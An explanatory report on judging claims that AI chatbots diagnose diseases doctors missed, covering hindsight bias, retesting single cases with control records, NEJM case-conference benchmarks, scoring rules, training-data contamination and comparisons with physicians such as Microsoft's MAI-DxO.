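In *Hindsight bias* (1988), Dawson, Arkes and colleagues studied 160 physicians and trainees at four clinicopathological conferences. Half of them estimated the probabilities of five diagnoses before the speaker announced the answer. The other half heard the answer first and then gave the estimates they thought they would have made without it. Of those who didn't know the answer, 30% ranked the correct diagnosis first, while 50% of those who knew it thought they would have done so. If the two halves were equally skilled, about two in five of the doctors who thought they would have ranked it first would not have. Less experienced doctors showed this bias consistently, while more experienced doctors showed it only on the easier cases.

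### Experiments on how doctors judge other doctors

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which something had gone wrong. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points.

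More recent experiments have found similar results. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024), Plaum, Visser and colleagues had 191 Dutch doctors rate the care in four written cases. In a case of abdominal pain, 84% of doctors who weren't told the outcome called the care adequate, as did 88% of those who read that the patient did well, but only 44% of those who read that the patient did badly. Doctors who read about the bad outcome also judged it more predictable, putting its likelihood at 32%, compared with 15% among those who weren't told the outcome.

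van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, tested missed diagnoses directly. In one of their cases, a trainee treats breathlessness as pneumonia and never considers a blood clot in the lung. In one version the antibiotics work. In the other the patient gets worse, because it was a clot. The 62 supervisors gave the trainees an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the trainee had missed the disease. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so identical reasoning passed or failed depending on luck.

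Knowing the answer affects which mistakes people see. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2016), Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino asked physicians with an interest in diagnostic error to look for thinking errors in eight ambiguous cases. The physicians reported twice as many errors when the ending implied that the diagnosis was wrong.

This research also applies to the error rates discussed earlier. Reviewers can decide that a doctor missed something only by looking back from a later diagnosis. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* warns that they will therefore overestimate how likely the right diagnosis was at the time.

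The possibility of hindsight bias does not show that the doctors in a particular story gave good care. Plaum and colleagues wrote their chest pain case to show poor care, and only 8% of doctors who were not told the outcome called the care adequate. Doctors in the same study were also less likely to order an ultrasound scan for a patient with abdominal pain if the patient had a history of a functional disorder, such as irritable bowel syndrome or fibromyalgia (75%, compared with 94% for other patients). Phoebe Tesoriere described a similar failure when she complained that doctors stopped looking once they suspected anxiety.

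### How the answer gets into an AI story

When the doctors and the chatbot had the same information, it is hard to argue both that the doctors were careless and that the chatbot was brilliant, though stories about missed diagnoses usually invite both conclusions. If the disease was obvious from the record, the doctors should have seen it, but the chatbot did nothing remarkable by finding it. If it was hard to see, the chatbot did well and the doctors have an excuse. Hindsight makes the disease look obvious, but people tend to hold that against the doctors without giving the chatbot less credit.

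Knowing the answer also affects how people summarize the case. Someone who knows that Alex had a tethered cord will include the uneven walk but may leave out the chewing and the dental expander, which took up the family's time without leading to the diagnosis. A reader who pastes this summary into a chatbot to see whether it can still solve the case is giving it a much easier problem than the doctors had.

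The choice of symptoms can greatly affect a model's diagnosis. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 1,034 computer-generated cases with some of the symptoms held back. The models put the exact diagnosis first in at most 11% of cases. When a separate program asked for the missing symptoms and passed them on, this rose to between 58% and 71%. The program also narrowed down the possible diseases, so the extra symptoms account for only part of the improvement. But a family that knows the diagnosis can hardly avoid giving a model some of the same help, because they know which symptoms turned out to matter.

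A study of 21 models at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, supports this. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the researchers revealed 29 standard cases to the models in stages. According to Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities*, every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when it had all the pertinent information, but the models did poorly at the earlier step of listing what the illness might be. The models dated from 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better at that step, but a summary written after the diagnosis still tests the easier part of the job.

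Prompts can lead the model as well. "Could a problem in his spine explain all of this?" gives away more than "What is wrong with my son?" Lauren Bannon asked ChatGPT what mimics rheumatoid arthritis, which directed it to look beyond that diagnosis. Even "17 doctors have missed this" is a hint that the common explanations have probably failed. It is fair for patients to ask questions like these, and a good hint may be what helps, but the person who gave it then deserves part of the credit.

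Once a test confirms a diagnosis, a patient can easily forget the other diseases a chatbot suggested. Five conversations with ten suggestions each can bring up to 50 diseases. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their predictions, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events that then happened. In the same way, a patient may sincerely remember the right disease as the chatbot's main answer when it was seventh on the list.

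Alex's case has been on news sites since 2023, so a chatbot with web search that is given his symptoms today could look up the diagnosis. Turning off web search doesn't fully solve this, because the story may be in the model's training data.

### Running a single case again

Testing the case again can remove much of this uncertainty, if the records still exist. The tester first needs the original conversation with its date, including any failed attempts, and the name of the model. The tester also needs to know whether web search was on and what information the chatbot carried over from earlier conversations. If the company has withdrawn the model, as OpenAI has with GPT-4, testing a newer model can show only whether the case is solvable now.

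Next, the tester gets a copy of the medical record as it stood just before the conversation. Someone who doesn't know the diagnosis should compile it and keep the false leads in. It should include the original scan report, not one written after the diagnosis. PSNet, a patient safety website run by a US government agency, notes that radiologists who know what happened to a patient interpret chest X-rays differently from those who don't. The tester then has two inputs to compare, the full record and the text the patient typed.

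The model should then answer many times, because its answer to a single case can vary even when its average score is steady. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on the same sets of medical questions. The standard deviation of its overall score was at most 0.4 points, but only 81% to 85% of the questions received the same score in all five runs. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares two runs of a diagnostic system called Doctorina on 150 cases. In 22 of them, one run ranked the right diagnosis first and the other did not, though technical failures may explain a few of these differences.

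Abbasian and colleagues repeated two queries 500 times on each model. For a patient with heart disease, one set-up produced 17 differently worded diagnoses. For a patient with a viral sore throat, several set-ups gave the same wrong answer, "acute tonsillitis", all 500 times. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models used exam questions and real patients with rare diseases, and found no correlation between how consistent a model was and how often it was right.

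Testers can't always switch the randomness off. Many models have a "temperature" setting that controls it, and at zero a model should always choose the most likely next word. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing personal details from medical notes, found that the output still varied at zero and that Claude Opus 4.8 did not accept the setting.

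A tester should also vary the wording, for example by putting the same facts in a different order, leaving out the family's theories, or translating the record. Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, gave five models 180 written cases in English and French. Four did better in English, by 0.4 to 0.9 points on an 18-point scale, while OpenAI's o3 showed no overall difference. Each model saw each case only once per language, so a difference between its two answers for any one patient could be due to chance. The title of *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (2025), a study of ten languages and 4,917 cases, suggests that language may matter little for recent models.

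### Control cases and scoring

Suppose the model names the disease in 14 of 20 runs on the patient's record. It might also name that disease for almost anyone with similar symptoms. To find out, the tester needs to run the same prompt on control cases, which are similar records from patients who turned out to have something else. These records should be as long and messy as the patient's.

If the model names the disease in 70% of runs on the true case but also for 6 of 20 control patients (30%), it is only about 2.3 times as likely to name the disease for the true case as for a control. For a patient with a 2% chance of having the disease beforehand, the model naming it would raise that chance to about 4.5%. The 2.3 is also uncertain because there are so few runs, with an approximate 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.8.

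Testing 20 controls would leave a lot of doubt even if the model named the disease for none of them. The exact 95% interval for its rate of false mentions would still reach 17%, so the ratio could be as low as about 4. Even if the 70% were exactly right, showing that the ratio is at least 50 would take about 260 control records with no false mentions. That is far more work than most people would do for one story, but a hospital with electronic records could manage it.

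Controls also reveal leading prompts. A question like "Could a problem in his spine explain all of this?" will make the model name spinal diseases more often in the controls as well as in the patient's runs.

A model's score depends heavily on how strictly the tester defines a correct answer. In the study by Abbasian and colleagues, GPT-5.5 listed the exact diagnosis first in 1.6% of cases when it answered without the missing symptoms. Its score rose to 27% if a disease in the same group of a standard medical classification counted as correct, and to 81% if the right broad category did. For Alex, the tester would have to decide in advance whether "hidden spina bifida" counts as naming a tethered cord.

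The scorers should be clinicians who don't know which record belongs to the patient in the story. They can judge how reasonable each list is without knowing the diagnosis, and another person can then check the lists against the reference standard. At least two clinicians should score every list, because their judgments may differ. In the study by Bazoge and colleagues, two physicians agreed fairly well on whether the final diagnosis was right but hardly at all on the quality of the differential diagnosis.

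Showing the same frozen record to new doctors who haven't heard the diagnosis can test the claim about the original doctors. If the new doctors rarely think of the disease either, the original doctors were probably not careless.

### What the possible results would show

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The model names the disease in most runs on the patient's record and for almost no controls. | It can recognise the disease from this record, and the original success was probably not luck. |
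| It names the disease often for the patient and for the controls. | It suggests this disease to many people with such symptoms, so the suggestion was weak evidence. |
| It names the disease in 1 of 20 runs for the patient. | The original answer was probably lucky, or came after many attempts, if the model is the same. |
| It succeeds with the patient's own text but not with the full record. | The patient's choice of details did much of the work. |
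| It succeeds only with web search on. | It may have found the published story, or it may have needed the medical literature. |
| It never names the disease. | The model may have changed, the conversation may have contained an extra clue, or the patient may remember it wrongly. |

A patient may be telling the truth even if the model names the disease only 1 time in 20. At that rate, someone who asks five times has a 23% chance of seeing it at least once.

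If the model succeeds only with web search, the tester can block pages about the case and try again. If the model still succeeds, it was probably using the medical literature, as a doctor might.

Even the best result would leave the model's hit rate on other patients unknown.

### Comparison with the Naranjo scale

Doctors face a similar problem when they suspect that a drug caused one patient's reaction. Many use the Naranjo scale, which dates from 1981 and has ten questions, each worth between −1 and 2 points. A total of 9 or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 a "probable" one, 1 to 4 a "possible" one, and 0 or less a "doubtful" one. Half of the questions have close counterparts in the test of an AI diagnosis.

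| Naranjo question | Points for yes / no | Counterpart for an AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 / −1 | Did the model name the disease before anyone else did? |
| Could something else have caused the reaction? | −1 / +2 | Could the diagnosis have come from a doctor, a relative or a website? |
| Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 / −1 | Does the model name the disease again in new runs? |
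| Did the reaction return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | Does the model name the disease for control patients? |
| Does objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 / 0 | Does a reference standard confirm the disease? |

Giving a patient a suspect drug again can be dangerous, so doctors often have to leave that question unanswered. Running a model again harms nobody and costs little, so a tester can measure how often it names the disease, while the scale records only a yes or a no. In the example above, the scale would add 2 points because the model names the disease again and subtract 1 because it also names it for some controls. That score is much less informative than the ratio of 2.3.

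One advantage of the scale for judging news stories is that an unknown answer scores zero. Alex's case would get 2 points because, by his mother's account, ChatGPT named the disease before the surgeon did, and 1 because the surgeon confirmed it. The other three questions would score zero, because nobody has published new runs or control cases and it is unclear whether the idea could have come from somewhere else. On these five questions his case would score 3, or "possible".

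## Benchmarks built from published cases

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers choose the cases before they know how a model will do, count every failure and mark all the answers in the same way. A benchmark therefore gives the total number of cases the model tried, which stories about individual diagnoses leave out. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, all 143 diagnostic clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2021 and September 2024. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of them. The exact 95% interval is 70.7% to 84.8%, compared with 2.5% to 100% for one success in one case.

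Editors still select the cases, because they want puzzles that somebody eventually solved. But they choose without knowing what a model would answer, so they don't favour its successes as a newspaper does. Their choice does limit which patients the 78.3% figure applies to.

### From 1959 to Dr. CaBot

In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted published a paper in *Science* that treated diagnosis as a problem in logic and probability. Brodeur and colleagues credit them with the idea of testing diagnostic computers on difficult cases. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had been printing such cases since 1923, in Richard Cabot's case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital.

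According to *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), the published cases generally end in a diagnosis confirmed by pathology. Researchers can therefore test a program by giving it only the text before the expert's discussion and comparing its diagnosis with the pathology.

Researchers gave the test to programs based on Bayes' rule, on hand-written rules and on symptom checklists. One was INTERNIST-1, an experimental "consultant" for internal medicine that its developers described in the *New England Journal* in 1982. Researchers at the time judged such programs too unreliable for practical use, according to *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the 2023 paper.

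In 2023 Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman tried GPT-4 on 70 CPCs. When Brodeur and colleagues gave the same 70 to o1-preview, it listed the exact diagnosis or something very close in 88.6% of them, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. The newer model did better in 17 cases, the older one in five, and they tied in 48.

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) introduces the largest collection, CPC-Bench, built from 7,102 CPCs going back to 1923. Its 47,648 questions cover ten tasks, including choosing tests, finding the right citation and reading medical images. The same team created Dr. CaBot, the system that Manrai showed in his lecture. CaBot is a reasoning model that can search 1.6 million medical abstracts up to 25 times per case.

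Five doctors read CaBot's discussions of 31 cases alongside those of the journal's experts, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly 26% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%, so they usually mistook the software for the expert. They also rated CaBot's discussions higher. But CaBot had been given two published discussions of similar cases and told to copy their style, and a convincing discussion can still be wrong about the diagnosis.

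### What counts as a right answer

The simplest score is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model ranks the right diagnosis first. For o1-preview it was 52%. Top-10 accuracy is always at least as high, because it counts a case as solved if the right diagnosis is among the first ten.

Brodeur and colleagues mainly used the Bond score, a scale from a 2012 comparison of diagnostic programs, which marks the whole list:

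| Bond score | What the list contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | The exact diagnosis |
| 4 | Something very close |
| 3 | Something related that might have helped |
| 2 | Something related but unlikely to help |
| 0 | Nothing close |

The list included the right diagnosis in 112 of the 143 cases (78.3%). If lists with something very close or potentially helpful also count, the figure rises to 140 cases (97.9%), but 28 of those "accurate" lists did not contain the patient's disease. A headline could truthfully use 52%, 78% or 98% for the same answers.

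The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) gives one example. (The journal version dropped the word "superhuman".) The patient had a skin infection caused by the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. o1-preview listed anthrax first, tularaemia second and the right infection third, so its answer scored 5 on the Bond scale but failed by top-1 accuracy. GPT-4 listed nine other conditions, most of them bacterial infections of the skin or the tissue beneath it. Its list scored 3, which would count as a success under the rule that produces 97.9%.

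Studies of GPT-4 have used very different rules for what counts as a correct diagnosis. Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, tested it on 75 consecutive cases from Massachusetts General. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* used 104 complex cases and also accepted any disease in the same chapter of ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, as the correct diagnosis. Each chapter covers a whole body system or type of illness.

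| What counted as correct | Study | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis listed first | Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues | 22% |
| Right diagnosis among the first three | Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues | 42% |
| Right diagnosis in the answer | *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* | 31.7% |
| A disease in the same ICD-10 chapter | *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* | 71.2% |
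| Exact or very close diagnosis in the list | Brodeur and colleagues | 72.9% |

The cases and prompts also differed, so the rule doesn't explain the whole spread. But the 31.7% and the 71.2% come from the same answers to the same cases.

Longer lists of possible diagnoses are more likely to include the right one. In a study by McDuff and colleagues, AMIE, a Google model trained for diagnosis, usually gave ten suggestions, while the doctors gave a median of six. When the researchers cut each of AMIE's lists to the length of the doctor's, the shortened lists still contained the right diagnosis in about 59% of the 302 cases, compared with 34% for doctors working without help.

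### How far the raters agree

Scoring a list of diagnoses requires judgment, such as whether "cutaneous anthrax" is close to an *Erysipelothrix* infection. Two doctors on Brodeur's team scored each of o1-preview's lists separately and gave the same score to 120 of the 143 (84%). They settled the rest by discussion. Both were co-authors and knew that every list came from the model.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

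κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the diagnoses it was 0.66, which researchers usually call substantial. (The team used a version that gives partial credit when two scores are close.)

The same doctors also scored the model's choice of which test to order next. They agreed on 87% of these plans, but kappa was only 0.26 because nearly all the plans got the top mark. Two raters who each gave the top mark to a random 90% of plans would agree by chance 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so agreement of 87% gives a kappa of only about 0.28. The raters scored 87.5% of the model's test choices as exactly right, but they saw few bad plans, so there is little evidence that they could recognise one.

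To mark thousands of cases, researchers often use another language model. Buckley and colleagues compared theirs, GPT-4.1, with doctors' marks on 1,467 lists, and it agreed with the doctors on 86% of them. If it mismarked 14% of correct lists and 14% of incorrect ones, a model that was right in 80% of cases would score 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 72%. Such errors matter less when comparing two models, because they affect both, but small differences between models may still be due to rater error.

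### Cases the model may have read

The answers to CPCs are in print. If a case was in a model's training data, the model's score on it partly measures memory. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely check for this problem, called contamination, directly. Instead, they compare the model's results on cases published before and after its training cutoff, the date at which the training text ends.

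The cutoff for o1-preview was October 2023. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of cases published before then and 73.5% of those published after (P = 0.59). If the cutoff made no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 59% of the time. Brodeur and colleagues report no evidence of a significant difference.

That is true, but the check was weak. The percentages are consistent with hits in 87 of 109 earlier cases and 25 of 34 later ones. With so few later cases, an approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from 8 points in favour of the later cases to 24 points in favour of the earlier ones. If the model's true hit rate were 10 points lower on unseen cases, a comparison of this size would detect the drop only about one time in five. The drop would have to be about 25 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

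Detecting a 10-point drop that reliably would require around 290 cases on each side of the cutoff. The journal published about 38 diagnostic cases a year in this period, so collecting the later group would take more than seven years, and by then few people would still be interested in o1-preview's results.

The later cases are more informative on their own. The right diagnosis was on o1-preview's list in 25 of the 34, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 56% to 87%. Even if memorization explains the entire gap, o1-preview probably listed the right diagnosis for more than half of the cases that were not in its training data.

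McDuff and colleagues looked for overlap between their cases and AMIE's training data. In the 56 cases without overlap, top-10 accuracy was slightly lower than in the full set (55.4% compared with 59.1%), but top-1 accuracy was higher (35.4% compared with 29.2%). If memory explained much of AMIE's success, both should have been clearly lower. Buckley and colleagues found similar results on newer cases. They also had to prevent CaBot's searches from returning the abstract of the case it was trying to solve.

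### When the answer is in the letter

Unpublished records avoid the problem of memorisation, but they can still reveal the answer. Buckley and colleagues gave CaBot, by then running on GPT-5.4, the letters doctors had written to refer 72 patients to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people who remain undiagnosed after extensive testing. Stories about AI and missed diagnoses are about patients like these.

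The paper's abstract says CaBot "identified the working diagnosis" in 50 of the 72 cases (69%). But according to the results section, those are the cases in which it named the right broad category of disease. It named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases (64%) and ranked it first in 35 (49%).

Buckley and colleagues also report that, in the 26 cases where the letter did not mention the diagnosis, CaBot named the specific disease or gene in eight (31%) and ranked it first in six (23%). If the 26 are part of the 72, as the wording suggests, it succeeded in 38 of the other 46 (83%), where a doctor had apparently already written down the diagnosis, perhaps as one possibility among several. The reference standard was also weak for 46 of the 72 patients, whose diagnosis the network had only suggested from their records, without a full evaluation.

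Eight out of 26 is still impressive for patients whose doctors had run out of ideas, though the exact confidence interval is wide, from 14% to 52%. The result can't be compared with the 4.8% yield at Boston Children's Hospital, because the researchers included only patients with a diagnosis to check against, and most of the Boston patients never received one.

### Six cases that nobody has published

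Brodeur and colleagues also used six cases from a 1994 study of four diagnostic programs. Researchers have never made these cases public, so that nobody can memorise them. o1-preview's median score was 97%. In an earlier experiment, doctors using their usual resources, such as web searches and reference works, had a median of 74% on the same cases.

These scores combine points for the initial suggestions, the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so they are not the percentage of cases diagnosed correctly. A doctor who named the right disease but wrote little about the alternatives would lose points.

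After adjusting for differences between cases and between doctors, the team estimated that o1-preview was 20.2 percentage points ahead. The 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 40.9, which just includes zero (P = 0.055). The comparison with GPT-4 is even less certain, with o1-preview 4.4 points ahead and an interval from 19 points behind to 28 points ahead. These six cases have the best protection against contamination, but they are too few to tell a small lead from a huge one, and the model answered each only once.

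### Dangerous diseases and probabilities

Another 20 cases came from NEJM Healer, a teaching programme with simulated patients. Two doctors used a ten-point scale to rate how well each answer set out its reasoning. o1-preview got full marks for 78 of 80 answers, while attending physicians, the senior doctors in a US hospital, got them for 28 of 80. Thorough written arguments score higher on this scale. Language models produce them easily, while busy doctors have little reason to write one for every case.

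For a patient, it matters more whether the list includes the diseases that would do serious harm if a doctor overlooked them. Earlier researchers had agreed on these "cannot-miss" diagnoses for 18 of the cases. Using only the information available at triage, when staff first decide how urgent a case is, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of them. Despite its very large lead in explaining its reasoning, the model was not significantly better at this than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the trainees. With 18 cases and most scores already high, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage.

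The team also asked for probabilities before and after a test result, using questions that 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had answered in an earlier study. The preprint gives the median answers:

| Case | Reference range | o1-preview | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25% to 42% | 70% | 80% |
| Urinary infection, after a positive test | 0% to 8.3% | 90% | 80% |
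| Reduced blood flow to the heart, after a positive test | 2% to 11% | 11% | 70% |

The model's estimate was far more accurate than the practitioners' on the heart case, but even further off than theirs on the urinary infection. Anyone who gives a 90% probability when the true figure is below 10% is neglecting the base rate. A model can do this and still score well on CPCs, which require only a ranked list of diagnoses.

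### What published cases leave out

Every case in the clinicopathological conference (CPC) series has a known diagnosis. The series includes no patients whose symptoms went away by themselves or whose illness remained unexplained, and no control cases, so it can't show how often a model names a disease for patients who don't have it.

The series also favours rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones. Suppose a set of symptoms can come from a common disease or a rare one, and the rare one accounts for 70% of published cases with those symptoms but only 2% of cases in an ordinary clinic. A model that always ranked the rare disease first would score 70% on the benchmark and 2% in the clinic. For someone like Kyra Benton, who had seen specialists for nearly 20 years, the benchmark score may be the better guide.

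By the time a case is published, clinicians have decided which findings matter, put them in order and left out most of the dead ends. Adam Rodman, a co-author of the *Science* paper, says the models are "really good at integrating information that a physician curates" (Narang, 2026, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*). He thinks they are poor at much of the work that comes before, such as examining the patient, phoning colleagues and investigating.

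Buckley and colleagues measured some of this effect. They split 377 CPCs into events, such as the months at home before admission or the first visit to a clinic, and gave them to OpenAI's o3 one at a time. After the first event, o3 listed the right diagnosis in 27% of cases. By the fifth, when doctors had gathered more facts, that figure had risen by 28 points, to about double.

They also removed normal findings, such as a remark that the patient had no swollen lymph nodes. A normal finding shows that a doctor thought it worth checking, which might give the model a hint. Top-1 accuracy fell by only about 2% to 3% on average, so the models were not relying heavily on these findings. The test kept the abnormal findings, which a doctor had also chosen to look for.

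McDuff and colleagues, whose model did very well on cases from clinicopathological conferences, call these cases "diagnostic puzzles" and warn that success on them doesn't measure competence in a doctor's other duties. Brodeur and colleagues partly addressed this objection by also testing a model on unedited emergency-room records.

### Making the model ask

Real patients don't arrive with a summary of their case. In CRAFT-MD, a method that Johri and colleagues published in 2025, the model has to find out what is wrong by questioning a second AI program that plays the patient. *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* describes CRAFT-MD as a test of whether an AI can lead a clinical conversation, take a complete history and make accurate diagnostic decisions.

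Another team tried the method on questions from neurosurgical board examinations. Their paper, *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, reports that diagnostic accuracy fell when they replaced the written case with a conversation. The medical facts were the same, so the models must have failed to ask for some of them or to put the answers together. In a related benchmark that Microsoft built from clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), a model must request each finding and test.

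A benchmark made of complete written cases can't show whether a model would have asked for a detail like the one Courtney volunteered about sitting cross-legged.

A simulated patient is still easier than a real one because it doesn't forget when the pain started or leave out something embarrassing, unless the researchers program it to. But models have improved at conversation since these studies, so the size of the drop is probably different for current models.

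### Whether models settle too early

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Mass General Brigham study of 21 models. The study's teaching cases came from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and require the reader to select all the correct options at each step. In many instances, the models failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", whereas doctors keep several possibilities open.

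If that is right, it is a serious weakness, because a model that settles on migraine at the first visit would repeat the mistake of a doctor who stops looking. But the scoring makes the failure rate hard to interpret. An answer fails unless it includes every correct option and no wrong one. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It would still fail about 80% of the time, because its chance of getting all ten right is 0.85^10, or about 20%.

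The average accuracy figures, which appear to give credit for partly correct answers, show a much smaller gap than a failure rate of four questions in five would suggest. In the study's regression analysis, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for the differential diagnosis than for the final diagnosis.

The failure rate also doesn't distinguish between lists that are too short and lists that are too long, though only a short list would suggest that the model settled on a diagnosis too early. A model that adds an unlikely disease fails in the same way as one that lists only migraine. Researchers could distinguish these errors by counting missing and unnecessary diagnoses separately.

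The team compared the models only with the answer key, so nobody knows how many doctors would have failed under the same rule. A single medical student marked each answer. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, although models designed for reasoning still did better than the others. In Mass General Brigham's press release, Marc Succi, the corresponding author, said that off-the-shelf models "are not ready for unsupervised clinical-grade deployment". That may be sound advice, but the study tested older models and did not use their strongest settings.

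### Scores of late-2026 models

The CPC results above also come from models that developers have since replaced. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* tests current models on 900 computer-generated patients, 640 with a serious problem and 260 without. Each model has to identify which patients need prompt attention and why. Unlike the CPCs, this benchmark penalises false alarms.

A model loses seven points for missing a serious case and one point for sending on a harmless one. It also loses a point if it recognises an emergency but names the wrong danger. The final score is 100 for a perfect set of answers and 0 for flagging every patient as a possible heart attack. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 73.5, but its lead over Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro is within the margin of error. GPT-6 Luna answered all 900 cases for $0.46 and GPT-6 Astra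 for $21.97, with no clear difference between their scores.

The leading models miss fewer than 10% of the serious cases but wrongly flag 20% to 40% of the harmless ones. Suppose a model catches 95% of serious cases, wrongly flags 30% of the others, and works in a clinic where 1 patient in 100 has something serious. Among 10,000 patients, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 2,970, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct. A clinic might accept that if checking each flagged patient took five minutes, but not if every flag led to a scan.

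Cortico Health Technologies, which sells clinical software, used some of the tested models to build the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 helped code the scoring rules, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra wrote the review of medical literature behind them. This could favour those three, although GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no such role, did about as well. The simulated patients cover only 49 conditions, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model could find a disease as rare as Phoebe Tesoriere's.

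## Which doctors the model is compared with

Whether a model is better than doctors depends on the comparator, which is the group of doctors researchers measure it against. Comparators differ in the doctors' specialty, the time they have and the resources they may use. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (October 2026) reported that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The same research supports accuracy ratios from 1.7 to almost four, depending on whether the doctors could look things up and which patients they had.

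### A test in which doctors and models have to ask

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, MAI-DxO, and a test that its developers also built, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark. The developers took 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025 and hid nearly all the information in them. A doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about a case. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil, which had not improved with drugs against infection. At each turn, they can ask about the patient's history and examination, order specific tests, or commit to a single final diagnosis.

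OpenAI's o4-mini acts as the gatekeeper. It has the whole published case, including the diagnosis, but releases a finding only when asked for it. It refuses vague requests, doesn't interpret results and gives no hints. In early trials it answered "Not Available" whenever the published case didn't mention a test. Doctors and models could tell from this that they were on the wrong track, so the researchers had the gatekeeper make up a plausible result instead.

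An invented result can also hint at the diagnosis, because the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it writes the result. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had leaked the diagnosis. With zero leaks in 508 replies, the exact 95% confidence interval for the leak rate extends to 0.7%. Doctors in the comparison made about 14 requests per case, so the review can't rule out leaks in up to one case in ten. These doctors would also have seen any leaks, so the leaks wouldn't necessarily favour the models.

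Another model, o3, marks the final diagnoses on a five-point scale. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores at least 4, which means the patient's care would stay largely the same. Since o3 also took the test, it might have given its own answers marks that were too high. Microsoft's physicians checked 112 diagnoses, half from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and half from doctors. They disagreed with o3's marks on five and thought four of those were too strict.

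The benchmark also adds up the cost of each diagnosis. A visit costs $300, however many questions the doctor or model asks in a row, and each test has a price from a large US health system's 2023 list. If cost didn't count, the best strategy would be to order every available scan and biopsy. The prices are rough and leave out the pain, risk and waiting that a test can involve.

### How MAI-DxO works

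MAI-DxO is a set of instructions and software that can run on many companies' models. It makes one model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could disprove it.
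- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After debating, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. One version can cancel tests after seeing their estimated prices. The most accurate version runs several panels separately and uses another panel to choose among their answers.

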